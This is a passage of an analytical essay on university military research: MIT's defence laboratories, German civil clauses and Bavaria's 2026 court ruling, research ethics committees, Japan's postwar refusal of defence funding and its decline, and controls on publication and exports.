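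Separating weapons laboratories from universities may have made military grants easier to recognise. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, an article in the activist magazine Science for the People, argues that military work either left the universities for a time or became more obvious there, which made it easier to scrutinise.

### Fenced-off laboratories today

American universities now run more than a dozen defence laboratories of this kind for the Pentagon. These "university-affiliated research centers" receive long-term contracts, employ their own research staff and can do classified work. The largest, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, has more than 8,000 employees. In 2020 it ran a DARPA contest in which an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In 2023 the air force chose Howard University in Washington to lead a centre for tactical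 autonomy, meaning military machines that act with little human direction.

The separation is also incomplete, despite the secrecy rules. Since 2019 the air force and MIT have run a joint AI programme in which military personnel work with researchers from both Lincoln and the campus.

### MIT's grants from the Israeli defence ministry

During the war in Gaza, student protesters demanded that MIT stop doing research for Israel's defence ministry. This was MIT's most heated recent dispute, and it involved no separate laboratory. Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, said in 2025 that the ministry's projects at MIT included the control of drone swarms and algorithms for pursuing a target. MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, refused to end the work because she would not compromise the faculty's academic freedom. *Some Notes on Recent Protests at MIT* (2024),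 an opinion essay in the student newspaper The Tech, sympathised with the protesters but judged that they had been "wholly unsuccessful" in changing MIT's position.

The protesters cited Vietnam-era campaigns as a precedent, but the laboratory that MIT gave up in 1970 designed weapons for deployment. Publishable research on how drones coordinate is much further from a finished weapon, and the 1969 panel would probably have allowed it. Moving the projects to a separate laboratory would not satisfy the protesters, because the work would continue and could become secret.

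Academic freedom is a reasonable defence of a professor who chooses an open project, but a weaker one of Lincoln, where MIT itself manages secret military research. To defend Lincoln, university leaders have to argue that the work itself is worth doing, and they have become more willing to say so. A critical essay in Jewish Currents (2025) observes that leaders who had rejected charges of complicity in Gaza were now praising their Pentagon-funded research to protect it from the Trump administration's cuts. MIT (2026) told its alumni in February that it plays "a key role" in national defence.

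## Civil clauses at German universities

About 70 German universities and colleges have adopted civil clauses, which commit their research to civilian or peaceful purposes. This is a simpler approach than MIT's, which was to move weapons research to a separate laboratory. Civil clauses are hard to enforce because the German constitution guarantees academic freedom to individual researchers, so a university can hardly forbid its professors to do military research.

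### What the clauses say

The University of Kassel adopted a clause in 2013 after a student campaign. Its wording closely followed that of the Technical University of Darmstadt, also in Hesse. Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the website of a staff campaign to keep the clause, quotes the text. Under the clause, research, teaching and study were committed "exclusively" to peaceful aims and "should" serve civilian purposes. The clause also directed research, especially the development of technical systems, towards civilian use.

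A commentary on the Darmstadt clause, available from the student union AStA TU Darmstadt, defines a purpose as the motive for an action, a result that someone wants and believes possible. It defines "civilian" as neither intended for the armed forces nor belonging to them. Because the clause says only that research "should" serve civilian purposes, which is less strict than "exclusively", the commentary allows exceptions in individual cases if they are justified separately.

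A robot that clears mines for the German army might qualify for an exception because its aim is arguably peaceful, even though its purpose is military. A drone that selects and attacks its own targets would be much harder to justify, though a researcher could argue that it helps keep the peace through deterrence.

Hochschule Bremen, a college of applied sciences separate from the University of Bremen, adopted a broader restriction in 2012. Its academic senate rejected projects with a "military use or aim" and called on staff and students to turn down such topics and funds, according to junge Welt's *Beschluß* (2012). A literal reading would exclude much computer vision research, because a project can have a military use that nobody intended. The University of Bremen had similarly asked its members in 1986 to refuse topics and money that could serve armaments.

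Some clauses apply to only part of an institution. The nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe has had a rule since 1956 limiting it to peaceful purposes. It later merged with the University of Karlsruhe, which had no civil clause. Hochschulen für den Frieden's *Bestehende Zivilklauseln* (2018), a list compiled by campaigners for such clauses, points out that the rule still covered only the nuclear side, so the rest of the merged institute could do arms research.

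### Who decides, and what a breach costs

Researchers usually make the first judgment about whether a project complies with the civil clause, because they know best what the project is for. At Darmstadt, they can take doubtful cases to the university's ethics committee. The staff campaign at Kassel was still asking in 2026 for a committee that could make binding decisions about the clause.

The penalty at Kassel was mild. According to the campaign, the university gave no additional money to projects that broke the clause. A group with a well-paid defence contract could probably manage without it.

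Stephan Theobald, a professor of hydraulic engineering and speaker of Kassel's senate, explains in Universität Kassel's podcast episode *Zivilklausel* why the university could not do much more. Speaking for himself, he says the university's constitution can appeal to researchers but cannot forbid them anything, because Germany's Basic Law lets them choose their own subjects. The same freedom protects his work on flooding and climate change from a minister who might want to stop it. German higher education law also generally entitles professors to accept outside research money if this does not interfere with their other duties.

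People disagree about how binding this makes a clause. AStA Uni Paderborn's *[Info] Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)* (2026), a student union's guide, calls a civil clause an "official and binding promise", while the Kassel campaigners describe theirs as a voluntary restriction. Both can be accurate, since a clause may bind the university as an institution without binding each professor. The university decides which chairs to create, which partnerships to sign and how to spend its own budget. Over twenty years, those decisions may affect its research more than refusing any single contract.

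Bremen has gone furthest in making its clause binding. The University of Bremen adopted Germany's first civil clause in 1986, as Böhm (2026) reports in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*. The clause was voluntary, and disputes over cooperation with the arms industry kept recurring, so in 2015 the state parliament wrote the principle into Bremen's higher education law. The law restricts research, teaching and study to peaceful purposes. It also requires each university to adopt a clause and a procedure for observing it, though each may decide whether to appoint a commission. The University of Bremen therefore could not drop its clause unless the state parliament changed the law, whereas Darmstadt could drop its own by changing the university's constitution.

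### Disputes over partners

The arguments at Bremen were about companies as well as particular projects, as they have been elsewhere. FIfF (2012), an association of computer scientists that works for peace, describes months of debate before one German university made its clause more precise. The debate covered externally funded professorships, cooperation with named companies, dual-use research and whether such a clause was workable.

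The University of Hamburg's student parliament (StuPa) wants the university to extend its civil clause and end its cooperation with Thales, a French arms and electronics company. It cites a current case in the faculty of mathematics, computer science and natural sciences, and complains that the university's leadership kept a related motion off the academic senate's agenda. The existing clause has evidently not ended the cooperation, but that is not necessarily a breach. Thales also makes civilian electronics, and a clause that restricts the purposes of research does not rule out a partner merely because it sells weapons.

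Refused projects are harder to trace than disputed ones. A researcher who expects a refusal may never apply, and companies often keep their contracts confidential. If a university has refused nothing, its clause may be discouraging military projects before anyone proposes them, or everyone may be ignoring it. Finding out would require comparing the defence contracts of similar departments with and without a clause, before and after the clause was adopted.

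### Bavaria's law of July 2024

Bavaria has taken the opposite course from Bremen. A law of 23 July 2024, meant to support the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr), forbids universities from restricting research to civilian uses. It also allows research results to be used for the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies.

Under another provision, universities "should" cooperate with the Bundeswehr. They had to do so if the Bundeswehr asked and the state's science ministry found that national security required it.

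In its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Förderung der Bundeswehr in Bayern* (2024), the universities' association Universität Bayern e.V. told the government that no Bavarian university had a real civil clause for the proposed ban to abolish. Activists sometimes proposed one through the student representatives, but the proposals failed by wide margins or never reached a vote. The association did not object to the ban and thought it might save time by preventing hopeless motions.

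The universities objected to compulsion. They complained that the draft law did not define national security or explain how the state would enforce cooperation. It was also unclear whether the duty fell on the university or on individual specialists, and the universities thought compelling individuals would be unconstitutional. They preferred incentives such as new posts and research money. They also wanted to remove the reference to NATO allies, because military use by some of them, such as Turkey or Hungary, might at times be politically awkward.

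Verfassungsblog's *Bayerns Weg zur Förderung der Bundeswehr* (2025) argued that the law interfered with universities' power to make their own rules, and questioned whether Bavaria had the authority to pass it. In February 2025 a trade union and many other claimants brought a *Popularklage* against the law in the Bavarian Constitutional Court. This procedure lets anyone challenge a Bavarian law for violating basic rights.

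### What the Bavarian court decided

The court's judgment, *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), struck down the duty to cooperate because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence. The duty depended on a request from the Bundeswehr and a finding about national security, so the judges treated it as a defence measure and saw it as a "foreign body" in university law. They upheld the general rule that universities "should" cooperate because it leaves the purpose open.

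The compulsion also violated academic freedom, because a law that restricts a freedom is invalid if the parliament had no authority to pass it. The judges said that forced cooperation noticeably interferes with the universities' academic freedom, but did not decide whether the federal parliament could justify such interference. The ruling therefore does not rule out a similar federal law.

The court found the challenge to the ban on civil clauses inadmissible because the claimants had not shown how the ban might violate one of their basic rights. It therefore did not decide whether the ban was constitutional.

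In explaining this, though, the judges held that the ban favours the academic freedom of individual researchers, because it removes a limit that a university might impose. Researchers who want to do only civilian work remain free to do so. The judges also rejected a reading under which the armed forces could simply take other people's results. The law only stops a university from using a civil clause to prevent inventors from putting their own results to military use.

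A university can also invoke academic freedom when it defends its researchers against the state. But according to the judgment, a civil clause does not defend their independence, because it excludes certain kinds of research. A university therefore cannot rely on its own academic freedom to impose one.

The Bavarian constitution separately protects the universities' right to govern themselves. The judges accepted that the ban affects a university's power to make its own rules. They did not decide whether universities have a right they can enforce in court, because even if they do, only a university or another holder of that right could sue. According to the court's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), no university or faculty was among the claimants.

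The left-wing newspaper junge Welt went further than the court when it reported that the judges had rejected all the claimants' other objections. It described the ban on civil clauses as the more serious part of the outcome. The ban remains in force, but the judges did not fully examine it. A university that wanted a civil clause could still challenge the ban on grounds of self-government, though its argument from academic freedom would now be weak. Such a case may never come, since Bavaria's universities told the government that they did not mind the ban.

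### Whose academic freedom

The claimants had argued that academic freedom includes a university's right to choose its research partners and set its own ethical standards. The Bavarian government called its law a "ban on a ban". It argued that the law prevented universities only from excluding military research completely, and that they could still make non-military research their main focus.

The government's argument is persuasive if a clause stops professors from doing research they want to do, but less so if, as Theobald says, a clause cannot forbid anything. Critics of civil clauses sometimes argue both that the clauses restrict research and that they cannot forbid it, but there is hardly any need for a law against a clause that restrains nobody. They can reply that a clause also restrains people through informal pressure. A doctoral student who depends on university money may give up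 a military topic because of a rule that no court would enforce against a professor.

Universities also have their own interest in the research they host, because they lend it their name, buildings and staff. MIT's experience with Lincoln Laboratory shows how hard it is to disown that research later. Individual academic freedom gives professors a good claim to choose their subjects, but a weaker claim to extra university money or a joint institute with an arms company. A clause limited to such funding and institutes would restrict researchers much less than a ban on military research.

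Bremen requires its universities to adopt a civil clause and Bavaria forbids it, so neither state leaves the decision to the universities. Anyone who objects to Bavaria's law because it limits university self-government has some reason to doubt Bremen's as well.

### Kassel, Paderborn and Bremen in 2026

Kassel's senate must approve any change to the university's constitution twice. In June 2026, it held its first vote and approved replacing the civil clause. It postponed the second vote after protests (n-tv, *Uni Kassel ringt um Zivilklausel*, 2026). The university invited staff and students to two public discussions on 13 and 14 October (Universität Kassel, *Responsibility and Science*).

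Opponents of the change used the extra time well. In a student ballot, 82 per cent of voters wanted to keep the clause, according to Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026). The share among all students may differ, since people who care about a rule are more likely to vote on it. A petition for the clause had 876 signatures by 3 November, according to the education union GEW Hessen. Nearly 50 signatories were professors, though some of the others came from outside the university.

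The senate approved the change on 4 November, as dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026) reported. About 400 people demonstrated while it met. Protesters then occupied a lecture hall until police ended the occupation early the next morning, according to Universität Kassel's *Kurzzeitige Hörsaalbesetzung beendet* (2026).

Campaigners also objected to the makeup of the senate, where Kassel's 319 professors hold nine of the 17 seats and its 21,131 students hold three. Professors have a majority at other German universities too, because the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1973 that they must have the decisive influence over research matters, to protect academic freedom. The constitutional protection of academic freedom, which also limits what a civil clause can do, therefore gives professors the most say over whether a university keeps one.

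The interviewer on Universität Kassel's podcast says the senate changed the clause rather than abolishing it, while the campaigners say the change abolishes it in practice. The version that passed in June commits the university to preserving peace, avoiding war and strengthening democracy. In it, the university asks researchers to be aware of how hard it is to separate civilian from potentially military uses, and promises to support them through an "orderly procedure". On the eve of the final vote, Hog (2026) noted in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* that the new version no longer explicitly excluded research for military purposes.

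The campaigners' reading of the text is more convincing. Under the old wording, someone could object that a project was military, but now an opponent would have to show that it did not serve peace, and a researcher could answer that strong armed forces prevent war. But if Theobald is right about the law, the old clause could not have stopped a determined professor either. The change may matter more to companies deciding whether to approach Kassel, which is in a region with a large arms industry.

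Paderborn's senate weakened its civil clause on 8 July. In its *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel* (2026), the student parliament complained that the main reason given was that such clauses were unconstitutional. It says this opinion came from the university's own employment lawyer and that nobody consulted a constitutional specialist. The students are a party to the dispute, but their complaint is reasonable, because the Bavarian judgment does not establish that civil clauses are unconstitutional in other states.

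The next dispute is in Bremen, where the conservative CDU and the liberal FDP announced on 3 December 2026 that they wanted to abolish the civil clause and would go to court. Henrike Müller, the Green politician who proposed writing the clause into law in 2015, is now the state's science minister and also wants to abolish it, according to Böhm. A court might now have to examine a civil clause directly, which the Bavarian judges did not do. Bremen's clause would probably be harder to defend than Kassel's, because a law requires it and a law can't be described as a mere appeal.

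### Can a university still tell civilian from military research?

Theobald's other reason for changing Kassel's clause was that it ignored dual-use research. His example is a thermal camera, which detects heat and is neither civilian nor military in itself. Mounted on a drone, it can find people lost in a forest or soldiers to attack. He accepts that some research is clearly civilian or clearly military, but says that in many fields it depends on how people later use the results.

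Stefan Stache, who represents a trade union list in the senate, replied before the vote that armies have always been able to use civilian goods. In his view, the purpose of research and teaching is what matters, and the university can still tell civilian purposes from military ones.

Theobald is talking about results and Stache about projects, so both can be right. The table shows how two rules would apply to invented projects. The first rule bars research done for a military purpose, and the second bars any research that could have a military use.

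| Project | Rule about purpose | Rule about possible use |
|---|---|---|
| A general method for training neural networks, with no user in mind | Allows it | Refuses it |
| Software that finds lost hikers in thermal images, for a rescue service | Allows it | Refuses it |
| The same software retrained to find soldiers, for an army | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| A mine-clearing robot for an army | Refuses it, unless the university grants an exception | Refuses it |

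Taken literally, a rule against research with a possible military use would prohibit most of a computer science department's work. Theobald's argument is a good reason to reject such a rule, but Kassel's old clause was mainly about purpose. A university can judge purpose from ordinary evidence, such as who is paying, what the contract requires, which images the software must be trained on and whether the sponsor can block publication.

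Some cases are hard to judge, although others remain clear. A defence ministry may pay for basic research without a particular weapon in mind, or a company may plan to sell the same product to rescue services and armies. Researchers and sponsors can also describe the same work differently, as they did at Stanford. If European research funding opens to projects that are "dual-use by design", more projects will have both civil and military purposes from the start. Under a rule about purpose, someone then has to decide how much military purpose is too much.

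A civil clause can keep a university from working for an army, but it does not stop anyone from using the university's published work, such as the rescue software, in weapons. This is the more serious weakness of a rule about purpose, and the EU's civilian-only research funding shares it.

The projects that a civil clause does exclude would probably still be done elsewhere. The Bundeswehr can turn to its own two universities, to companies or to the defence institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, a large organisation for applied research. A single university's clause therefore probably matters less than a refusal by most of a country's scientists, which scientists in Japan attempted after the Second World War.

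### Ethics committees for security-relevant research

Many German universities now have committees, called *Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung* (KEFs), that review individual projects for their risks. They grew out of a dispute over virus research. In 2012 two papers described experiments that had altered viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous, and German politicians and scientists debated whether to regulate such research by law. Scientists argued that they should regulate themselves. In 2015 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public research funder, and the national academy Leopoldina set up a joint committee to promote self-regulation.

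Britta Siegmund, a medical professor who co-chairs the joint committee, explains its approach in Dreyer's interview *Militärforschung* (2026). Responsibility lies with the scientist leading a project, who can ask a KEF for advice about possible dangers. A university deciding whether to support a project can also ask for this advice. Siegmund sees the KEFs as protection for researchers and thinks many lead scientists do not realise that they are responsible.

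The joint committee worries about knowledge, products or technologies that a third party could use directly to cause significant harm to humanity, life, dignity or democracy. The word "directly" makes the definition narrow, and Siegmund says that with such a strict definition, not much research is left.

Most of the civilian research that ends up in weapons would probably pass this test. Nobody can use a method for recognising vehicles directly in an attack, because an army still has to add military images, a drone and a warhead. Finished software for guiding attack drones might fail, but if the Bundeswehr had ordered it, the committee would have to decide whether a country's own army counts as a third party that might do harm. A KEF could therefore approve a weapons project that a civil clause would exclude, and object to a civilian experiment with viruses that the clause would allow.

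Concern about dual-use research in Germany has also shifted towards foreign partners. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2024), a foundation close to the CDU, observes that the debate since Russia's invasion of Ukraine has been about sensitive technology spreading to other countries, so working with Russia or China now looks risky. Siegmund likewise says that the joint committee has had to pay more attention to the aims and values of partner institutes abroad. A committee with these priorities may keep some research out of a rival's weapons without restricting research for Germany's own.

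Still, a committee can question the researchers, look at the contract and suggest changes, such as leaving out a dataset or a partner, which a clause in a university's constitution cannot do. The Kassel campaigners wanted to combine such review with the old clause. They proposed an elected commission with its own budget, which would report to the whole university and make decisions binding on it. Such a commission could refuse a project extra money or a formal partnership, but if it tried to forbid a professor to do the research at all, it would face the same constitutional limit as the clause.

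## Japan's refusal of military research and its decline

Most Japanese universities avoided military research for decades, under a norm that the country's scientists jointly adopted after the Second World War. Since 2015 the defence ministry has run a research fund open to universities, public research institutes and companies. Companies never adopted the scientists' norm, so comparing their applications with those of universities is the nearest thing to an experiment on the effect of a nationwide refusal. Universities largely ignored the fund for six years and then applied in large numbers.

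### The Science Council's statements

The Science Council of Japan has been the national body for the country's scientists since 1949. It formally came under the Cabinet Office but worked independently, and its 210 members represented some 840,000 researchers, according to an editorial in The Japan Times. In 1950 the Council declared that scientists would never take part in research for war, out of remorse for their help with the Second World War. It renewed the vow in 1967, after news that the US military had helped pay for an international physics conference in Japan, and broadened the wording to cover research for military purposes in general.

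The defence ministry's new fund led the Science Council of Japan to re-examine its vow. Its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed both earlier statements but argued mainly from academic freedom. Governments have often restricted science or mobilised it for their own ends, so researchers need autonomy and an unrestricted right to publish. The Council feared that military sponsors would steer the research and demand secrecy during and after a project. It objected that the ministry chose projects with future defence equipment in mind, and that the ministry's own officials, not outside experts, supervised the work. It wanted the government to spend more on civilian research instead.

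The Council asked each university to review the aims, methods and possible applications of proposals that might serve military research. It did not tell universities to refuse the money, and it had no power to do so. Because others can put results to uses a scientist opposes, it advised particular care about the source of funding before work begins.

The defence ministry's present terms meet some of these objections. According to its guide for applicants (March 2026), outside academics select the projects, researchers can publish freely, and the ministry neither gives them secrets nor classifies their results. An official still follows each project as an adviser but may not change the plan against the researcher's will. The selection committee does not consider whether a proposal could be used in defence equipment. However, the ministry chooses research themes that it expects to help future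 defence research, so it influences the direction before anyone applies. The lead researcher must also be a Japanese citizen, which is hard to reconcile with the Council's wish to keep research open to foreigners.

In July 2022 the Council said it was "unrealistic" to draw a clear line between technologies that can and cannot serve defence, or to judge every case by the same criteria. The Council had already asked universities in 2017 to judge proposals individually, so Asia Education Review seems to overstate the change when it calls this a reversal. But a university that wanted to apply could now cite the Council in its favour, which would have been difficult before.

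### Twelve years of applications

The fund belongs to the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency, the part of the defence ministry that develops and buys equipment. In 2015 an agency official, Asonuma, wrote in the CISTEC Journal that the boundary between civilian and defence technology was blurring and that the ministry wanted an efficient way to take in dual-use technology. The fund pays only for basic research. Its grants now range from ¥13 million a year for a small project to ¥2 billion over five years for a large one.

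The table's figures up to 2025 come from the ministry, and those for 2026 come from the Japanese news agency Kyodo, as relayed by Sputnik (October 2026). "Universities" includes technical colleges and research institutes that universities share.

| Fiscal year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | All applications | University awards | All awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 109 | 4 | 9 |
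| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 44 | 5 | 10 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 104 | 0 | 14 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 73 | 3 | 20 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 101 | 3 | 21 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 120 | 2 | 21 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 91 | 5 | 23 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 102 | 1 | 24 |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 119 | 5 | 23 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 203 | 8 | 25 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 340 | 20 | 49 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 560 | 30 | 47 |

Some news reports, including one from the Chinese state agency China News Service (November 2026), put the number of university applications in 2023 at 28, but the ministry counted 23. Universities won 28 awards between 2015 and 2023, so someone probably mistook that total for the number of applications in 2023.

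### Why universities stayed away

The largest fall in university applications, from 58 to 23, came in 2016, a year before the Council's statement. Applications from institutes and companies fell just as steeply that year, from 51 to 21, so the cause was not specific to universities. The low odds of success may have deterred applicants, since only one in twelve had won a grant the year before.

The effect of the norm is easier to see in 2017, when the fund's budget had grown eighteenfold. Institutes and companies responded with 82 applications, nearly four times as many as in 2016, while universities sent 22, about the same as the year before. If university applications had grown as much as the others, there would have been about 90.

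That estimate is rough, partly because the ministry was now offering much larger grants, which suited companies better. But the larger grants do not explain the gap. The ministry's summary of the 2017 applications lists the large projects separately, and without them, applications from institutes and companies still tripled, to 65, while universities sent 21.

The ministry opened the 2017 call on 29 March, five days after the Council issued its statement. The timing fits the view that the Council kept universities away, but academics had already been arguing about the fund for months, and some universities might have avoided a suddenly much larger military programme without any advice. The further decline, to nine applications in 2019, could mean that universities were setting up the reviews the Council had asked for and turning proposals down, or that researchers had stopped asking for approval.

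### Why they came back

Between 2022 and 2026, applications from institutes and companies roughly tripled, from 91 to 269, while university applications rose about 26-fold, from 11 to 291. Some of the increase therefore had causes that affected all applicants, but those causes do not explain most of the growth at universities.

The fund's growth is a poor explanation for the decline in universities' refusal of military research. The budget grew by only about a quarter over those years, and universities had ignored a far bigger increase in 2017.

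Tighter university budgets are a more plausible explanation, though the timing fits poorly. In an October 2026 editorial, the regional newspaper Shinano Mainichi Shimbun blames the decline in state grants since the national universities became separate corporations in 2004, and compares the government's treatment of them to starving out a besieged town. China News Service puts the cut at more than 10 per cent. Most of the cut came before the fund existed, however, so universities were already short of money in the years when they rarely applied to it. Rising prices and a weak yen have since made the shortage worse. Lack of money probably tempted universities throughout, but the norm against military research restrained them until that norm weakened.

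The Council's 2022 opinion came in July, too late to affect that year's call, which would normally have closed in May. University applications doubled the next year, but the increase was only 12 and just returned them to the level of 2016 and 2017.

In 2025 the defence ministry began offering subsidies for scientists' own research alongside the research it commissioned under contract. Universities had complained that taking orders from a defence agency made it hard for them to apply. Equipment bought for a commissioned project normally goes back to the agency when the project ends, while equipment bought with a subsidy goes to the researcher's institution. Companies cannot receive the subsidies. University applications nearly tripled that year, and 29 of the 49 awards were subsidies, according to a ministry poster on the fund.

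University applications more than doubled again in 2026, although only 14 of the 47 awards were subsidies. These figures don't show whether the subsidies were the main attraction, because a researcher can submit the same proposal for both kinds of funding and let the agency choose.

The ministry also added medicine to its themes in 2026, including emergency care, regenerative medicine and the treatment of post-traumatic stress. Medicine won 11 awards, more than any other field. If its share of applications matched its share of awards, it drew about 130 applications, more than half of that year's total increase. It could also account for all ten of the extra awards that universities won. Shimbun Akahata (July 2026), the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, argued that the government was preparing for a war in which many soldiers would be killed or lose limbs. Even if that is right, research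 on treating wounded soldiers is very different from developing weapons that select their own targets.

Some universities have dropped their own bans. Shinshu University, in central Japan, barred its researchers from applying to the fund until November 2025 because it feared that the military would use their results. It won three awards in 2026, one of them for storing hydrogen and methane at ordinary pressure. The university says that it reviewed the applications strictly, but the Shinano Mainichi complains that the procedure is unclear. According to another Shimbun Akahata editorial (October 2026), 19 universities won awards in 2026, and 11 of them, including Osaka, Nagoya and Keio, had never won before. So the growth comes partly from universities that are new to the fund.

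Russia's invasion of Ukraine and growing concern about China changed the security climate at the same time. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) names both financial pressure and geopolitical instability as reasons for the shift. The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that academia's attitude to defence "has clearly changed" (J-CAST News, October 2026). Ministry officials partly credited their own efforts to publicise the fund.

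Nobody can divide the increase among these causes, because several of them changed within two or three years of each other. A survey asking applicants why they had not applied earlier would help more than more years of totals. Most likely, the norm weakened first, and subsidies and medical themes then let universities take the money in a way their staff would accept.

Universities submitted 53 per cent of all applications in 2015 and 52 per cent in 2026. This suggests they might have applied in large numbers all along without the norm against military research. But that norm, which had lasted since 1950, gave way within about four years.

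### Military research outside the fund

The application figures cover one fund and list each project under its leader's institution. University scientists can work on company-led projects, and the ministry lets partner institutions stay anonymous. Some universities may therefore have taken part quietly in the years when universities submitted few applications.

Civilian research can also reach the defence ministry without an application to its fund. Each year the ministry searches other ministries' research for projects that match its needs, then stays in contact with the people running them as results appear. A Cabinet Secretariat summary for fiscal 2026 lists 90 such projects in energy, sensing and computing alone, with budgets of about ¥130 billion, ten times the size of the defence ministry's fund. The projects belong to national research institutes or are commissioned by the other ministries,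 and the scientists working on them may never have decided whether to do military research.

The norm against military research did not restrict publication. Japanese computer scientists went on publishing their work on vision and robotics, and the Ministry of Defense could read it like anyone else. The refusal mostly deprived the ministry of research tailored to its themes.

### AI and autonomous weapons

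Few of the fund's awards seem to concern autonomy. The ministry offered 23 themes in 2026, including AI, the control of several drones at once, and navigation that does not depend on outside signals. After medicine, the largest fields were materials, with seven awards, and energy, with six. The other 20 themes shared 23 awards, so AI and drones probably received only a handful between them. The Chinese magazine Globe (November 2026) cites work on high-power transistors at Nagoya University, and on materials for 3D printing and a model of aircraft turbine blades at Osaka, all typical of basic research with many uses.

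Some of the research moves towards unmanned vehicles. Defence ministry officials wrote in a review of the fund that its results could not go straight into equipment. In 2020 they therefore started a second programme to develop promising ones further. They give the example of a method for sending data through water by light. Researchers supported by the fund made it work at high speed, and the agency's laboratory then took it up, aiming to link future unmanned craft.

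The refusal may have slowed Japan's military AI, but the evidence is thin. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the defence ministry asks for a system to help commanders of joint operations choose targets and make decisions. It plans to build this system quickly from existing foreign technology, while strengthening Japan's own. Officials evidently did not think domestic technology was ready. The request does not explain why, and a country in a hurry might buy foreign technology even if its universities had been willing to help.

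Japan also spent little on defence research overall. In 2021 Shigenori Mishima, then the agency's top technical official, said in a presentation on civilian technology that the ministry received only about 3 per cent of the government's science budget of roughly ¥4 trillion. He added that the civilian sector was investing heavily in AI and robotics and advancing fast. With so little money for research, the military could well have fallen behind even if every academic in Japan had been willing to work with it.

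The fund still had as many projects as it could afford, as the American Star Wars programme did when thousands of academics refused its money. From 2017 to 2022 it made 123 awards, of which companies won 62, public institutes 47 and universities 14. About a fifth of applications succeeded, whether or not they came from universities, and the budget was limited, so more awards to universities would have meant fewer for everyone else. The ministry did lose the ideas that university scientists would have proposed, some of which may have been better than the ones it paid for.

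If the refusal did delay a weapon, the delay may not be visible yet, because basic research from 2017 would often take more than a decade to be used in one. Meanwhile, the ministry's laboratories worked on autonomy themselves. The programme of an agency symposium, published by drone.jp, lists talks on putting AI into drones, countering swarms and letting one person control several aircraft. Yutaka Matsuo, a leading AI professor at the University of Tokyo, gave a lecture there on what generative AI could do for defence. Although a lecture is a weaker tie than a research contract, it shows that university AI researchers and the ministry were already growing closer.

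### Japan's plans for 2026 and after

The government's support for defence research now extends beyond one small fund. On 27 March 2026 the cabinet adopted its seventh basic plan for science, technology and innovation, which describes science as indispensable to achieving national security goals, according to Shimbun Akahata (May 2026). Globe reports that the plan also calls for universities, national institutes, companies and start-ups to develop dual-use technology together, from basic research onwards.

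Under a strategy adopted on 10 July, the government wants to set up research bases outside universities by fiscal 2030, Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* reported. The bases would bring together scientists from many institutions under measures to prevent leaks. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that combining research with practical use was essential for "winning in both technological innovation and business competition". The defence ministry makes a similar economic argument in its budget request. It wants to lead the development of dual-use technology and be an early customer for the results, so that defence spending also helps the economy grow.

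Koizumi made a more directly military case in a message to the agency's symposium in November. He said that drones, AI and electronic warfare were changing how wars are fought and that Japan had to adopt new technology faster (Phoenix TV, November 2026). At the same event, the ministry proposed that the existing fund should, in principle, be turned entirely into subsidies. It is also considering a new corporation to promote defence innovation, arms exports and domestic production.

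Another programme, planned for 2027, would change the relationship more. Researchers now propose their own projects within the present fund's broad themes, but under the new programme the ministry would set a specific defence problem and commission universities, institutes and companies to solve it, according to Shimbun Akahata (November 2026). Universities would do the early research, and companies would then develop it until it could be used in weapons. The newspaper objects that this would make universities subcontractors of the defence ministry. That objection follows from the programme's design, although the newspaper belongs to a political party and has long opposed such work. The Science Council's 2017 worry about government direction would apply much more strongly to this programme than to the fund the council was criticising.

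Other critics worry about pressure on scientists. China News Service quotes Kodera, the secretary-general of an academic alliance against military research, as saying researchers who depend on defence money will have to do what the government wants. The Shinano Mainichi adds that academics are less able to resist because the government has turned the Science Council from a state body with guaranteed independence into a separate corporation. Parliament passed the law for that change in June 2025, after that year's call for applications had closed. The law therefore cannot explain the first big rise in university applications, but it may have contributed to the second.

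Reports differ on where the secure research would take place. Shimbun Akahata describes a base inside a university, open only to people with security clearance and modelled on the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins. Jiji reports that the bases will be outside universities. The Johns Hopkins laboratory belongs to the university but has its own site, so both descriptions may refer to the same idea. The ministry could answer the fear of secrecy about its fund by promising that researchers may publish everything, but that promise would be hard to make for a base that admits only people with clearance.

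## Controls on publication, exports, licences and weapon use

Boycotts, civil clauses and Japan's long refusal were meant to keep researchers from doing military work. Once the research exists, governments and suppliers can restrict who learns about it, which chips can run it, what its licence permits and how an army uses the resulting weapon. Rules on how weapons are used interfere least with science, but they need the consent of the governments that want the weapons.

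### Open publication

In August 1982 the Pentagon had about a hundred unclassified papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, examined how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union. The panel found that a good deal was getting there, but very little through universities and scientific papers. The Soviet Union relied mainly on spying and buying equipment.

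In 1985, President Reagan issued directive NSDD-189, which told the government to either classify research or leave it open. This ruled out a middle category of unclassified results that scientists may not discuss.

If a professor in Ohio explains controlled technology to a Chinese doctoral student, the US Commerce Department normally treats that as an export to China, which may need a licence. But the export rules exempt research that a laboratory intends to publish, along with published papers and most public source code.

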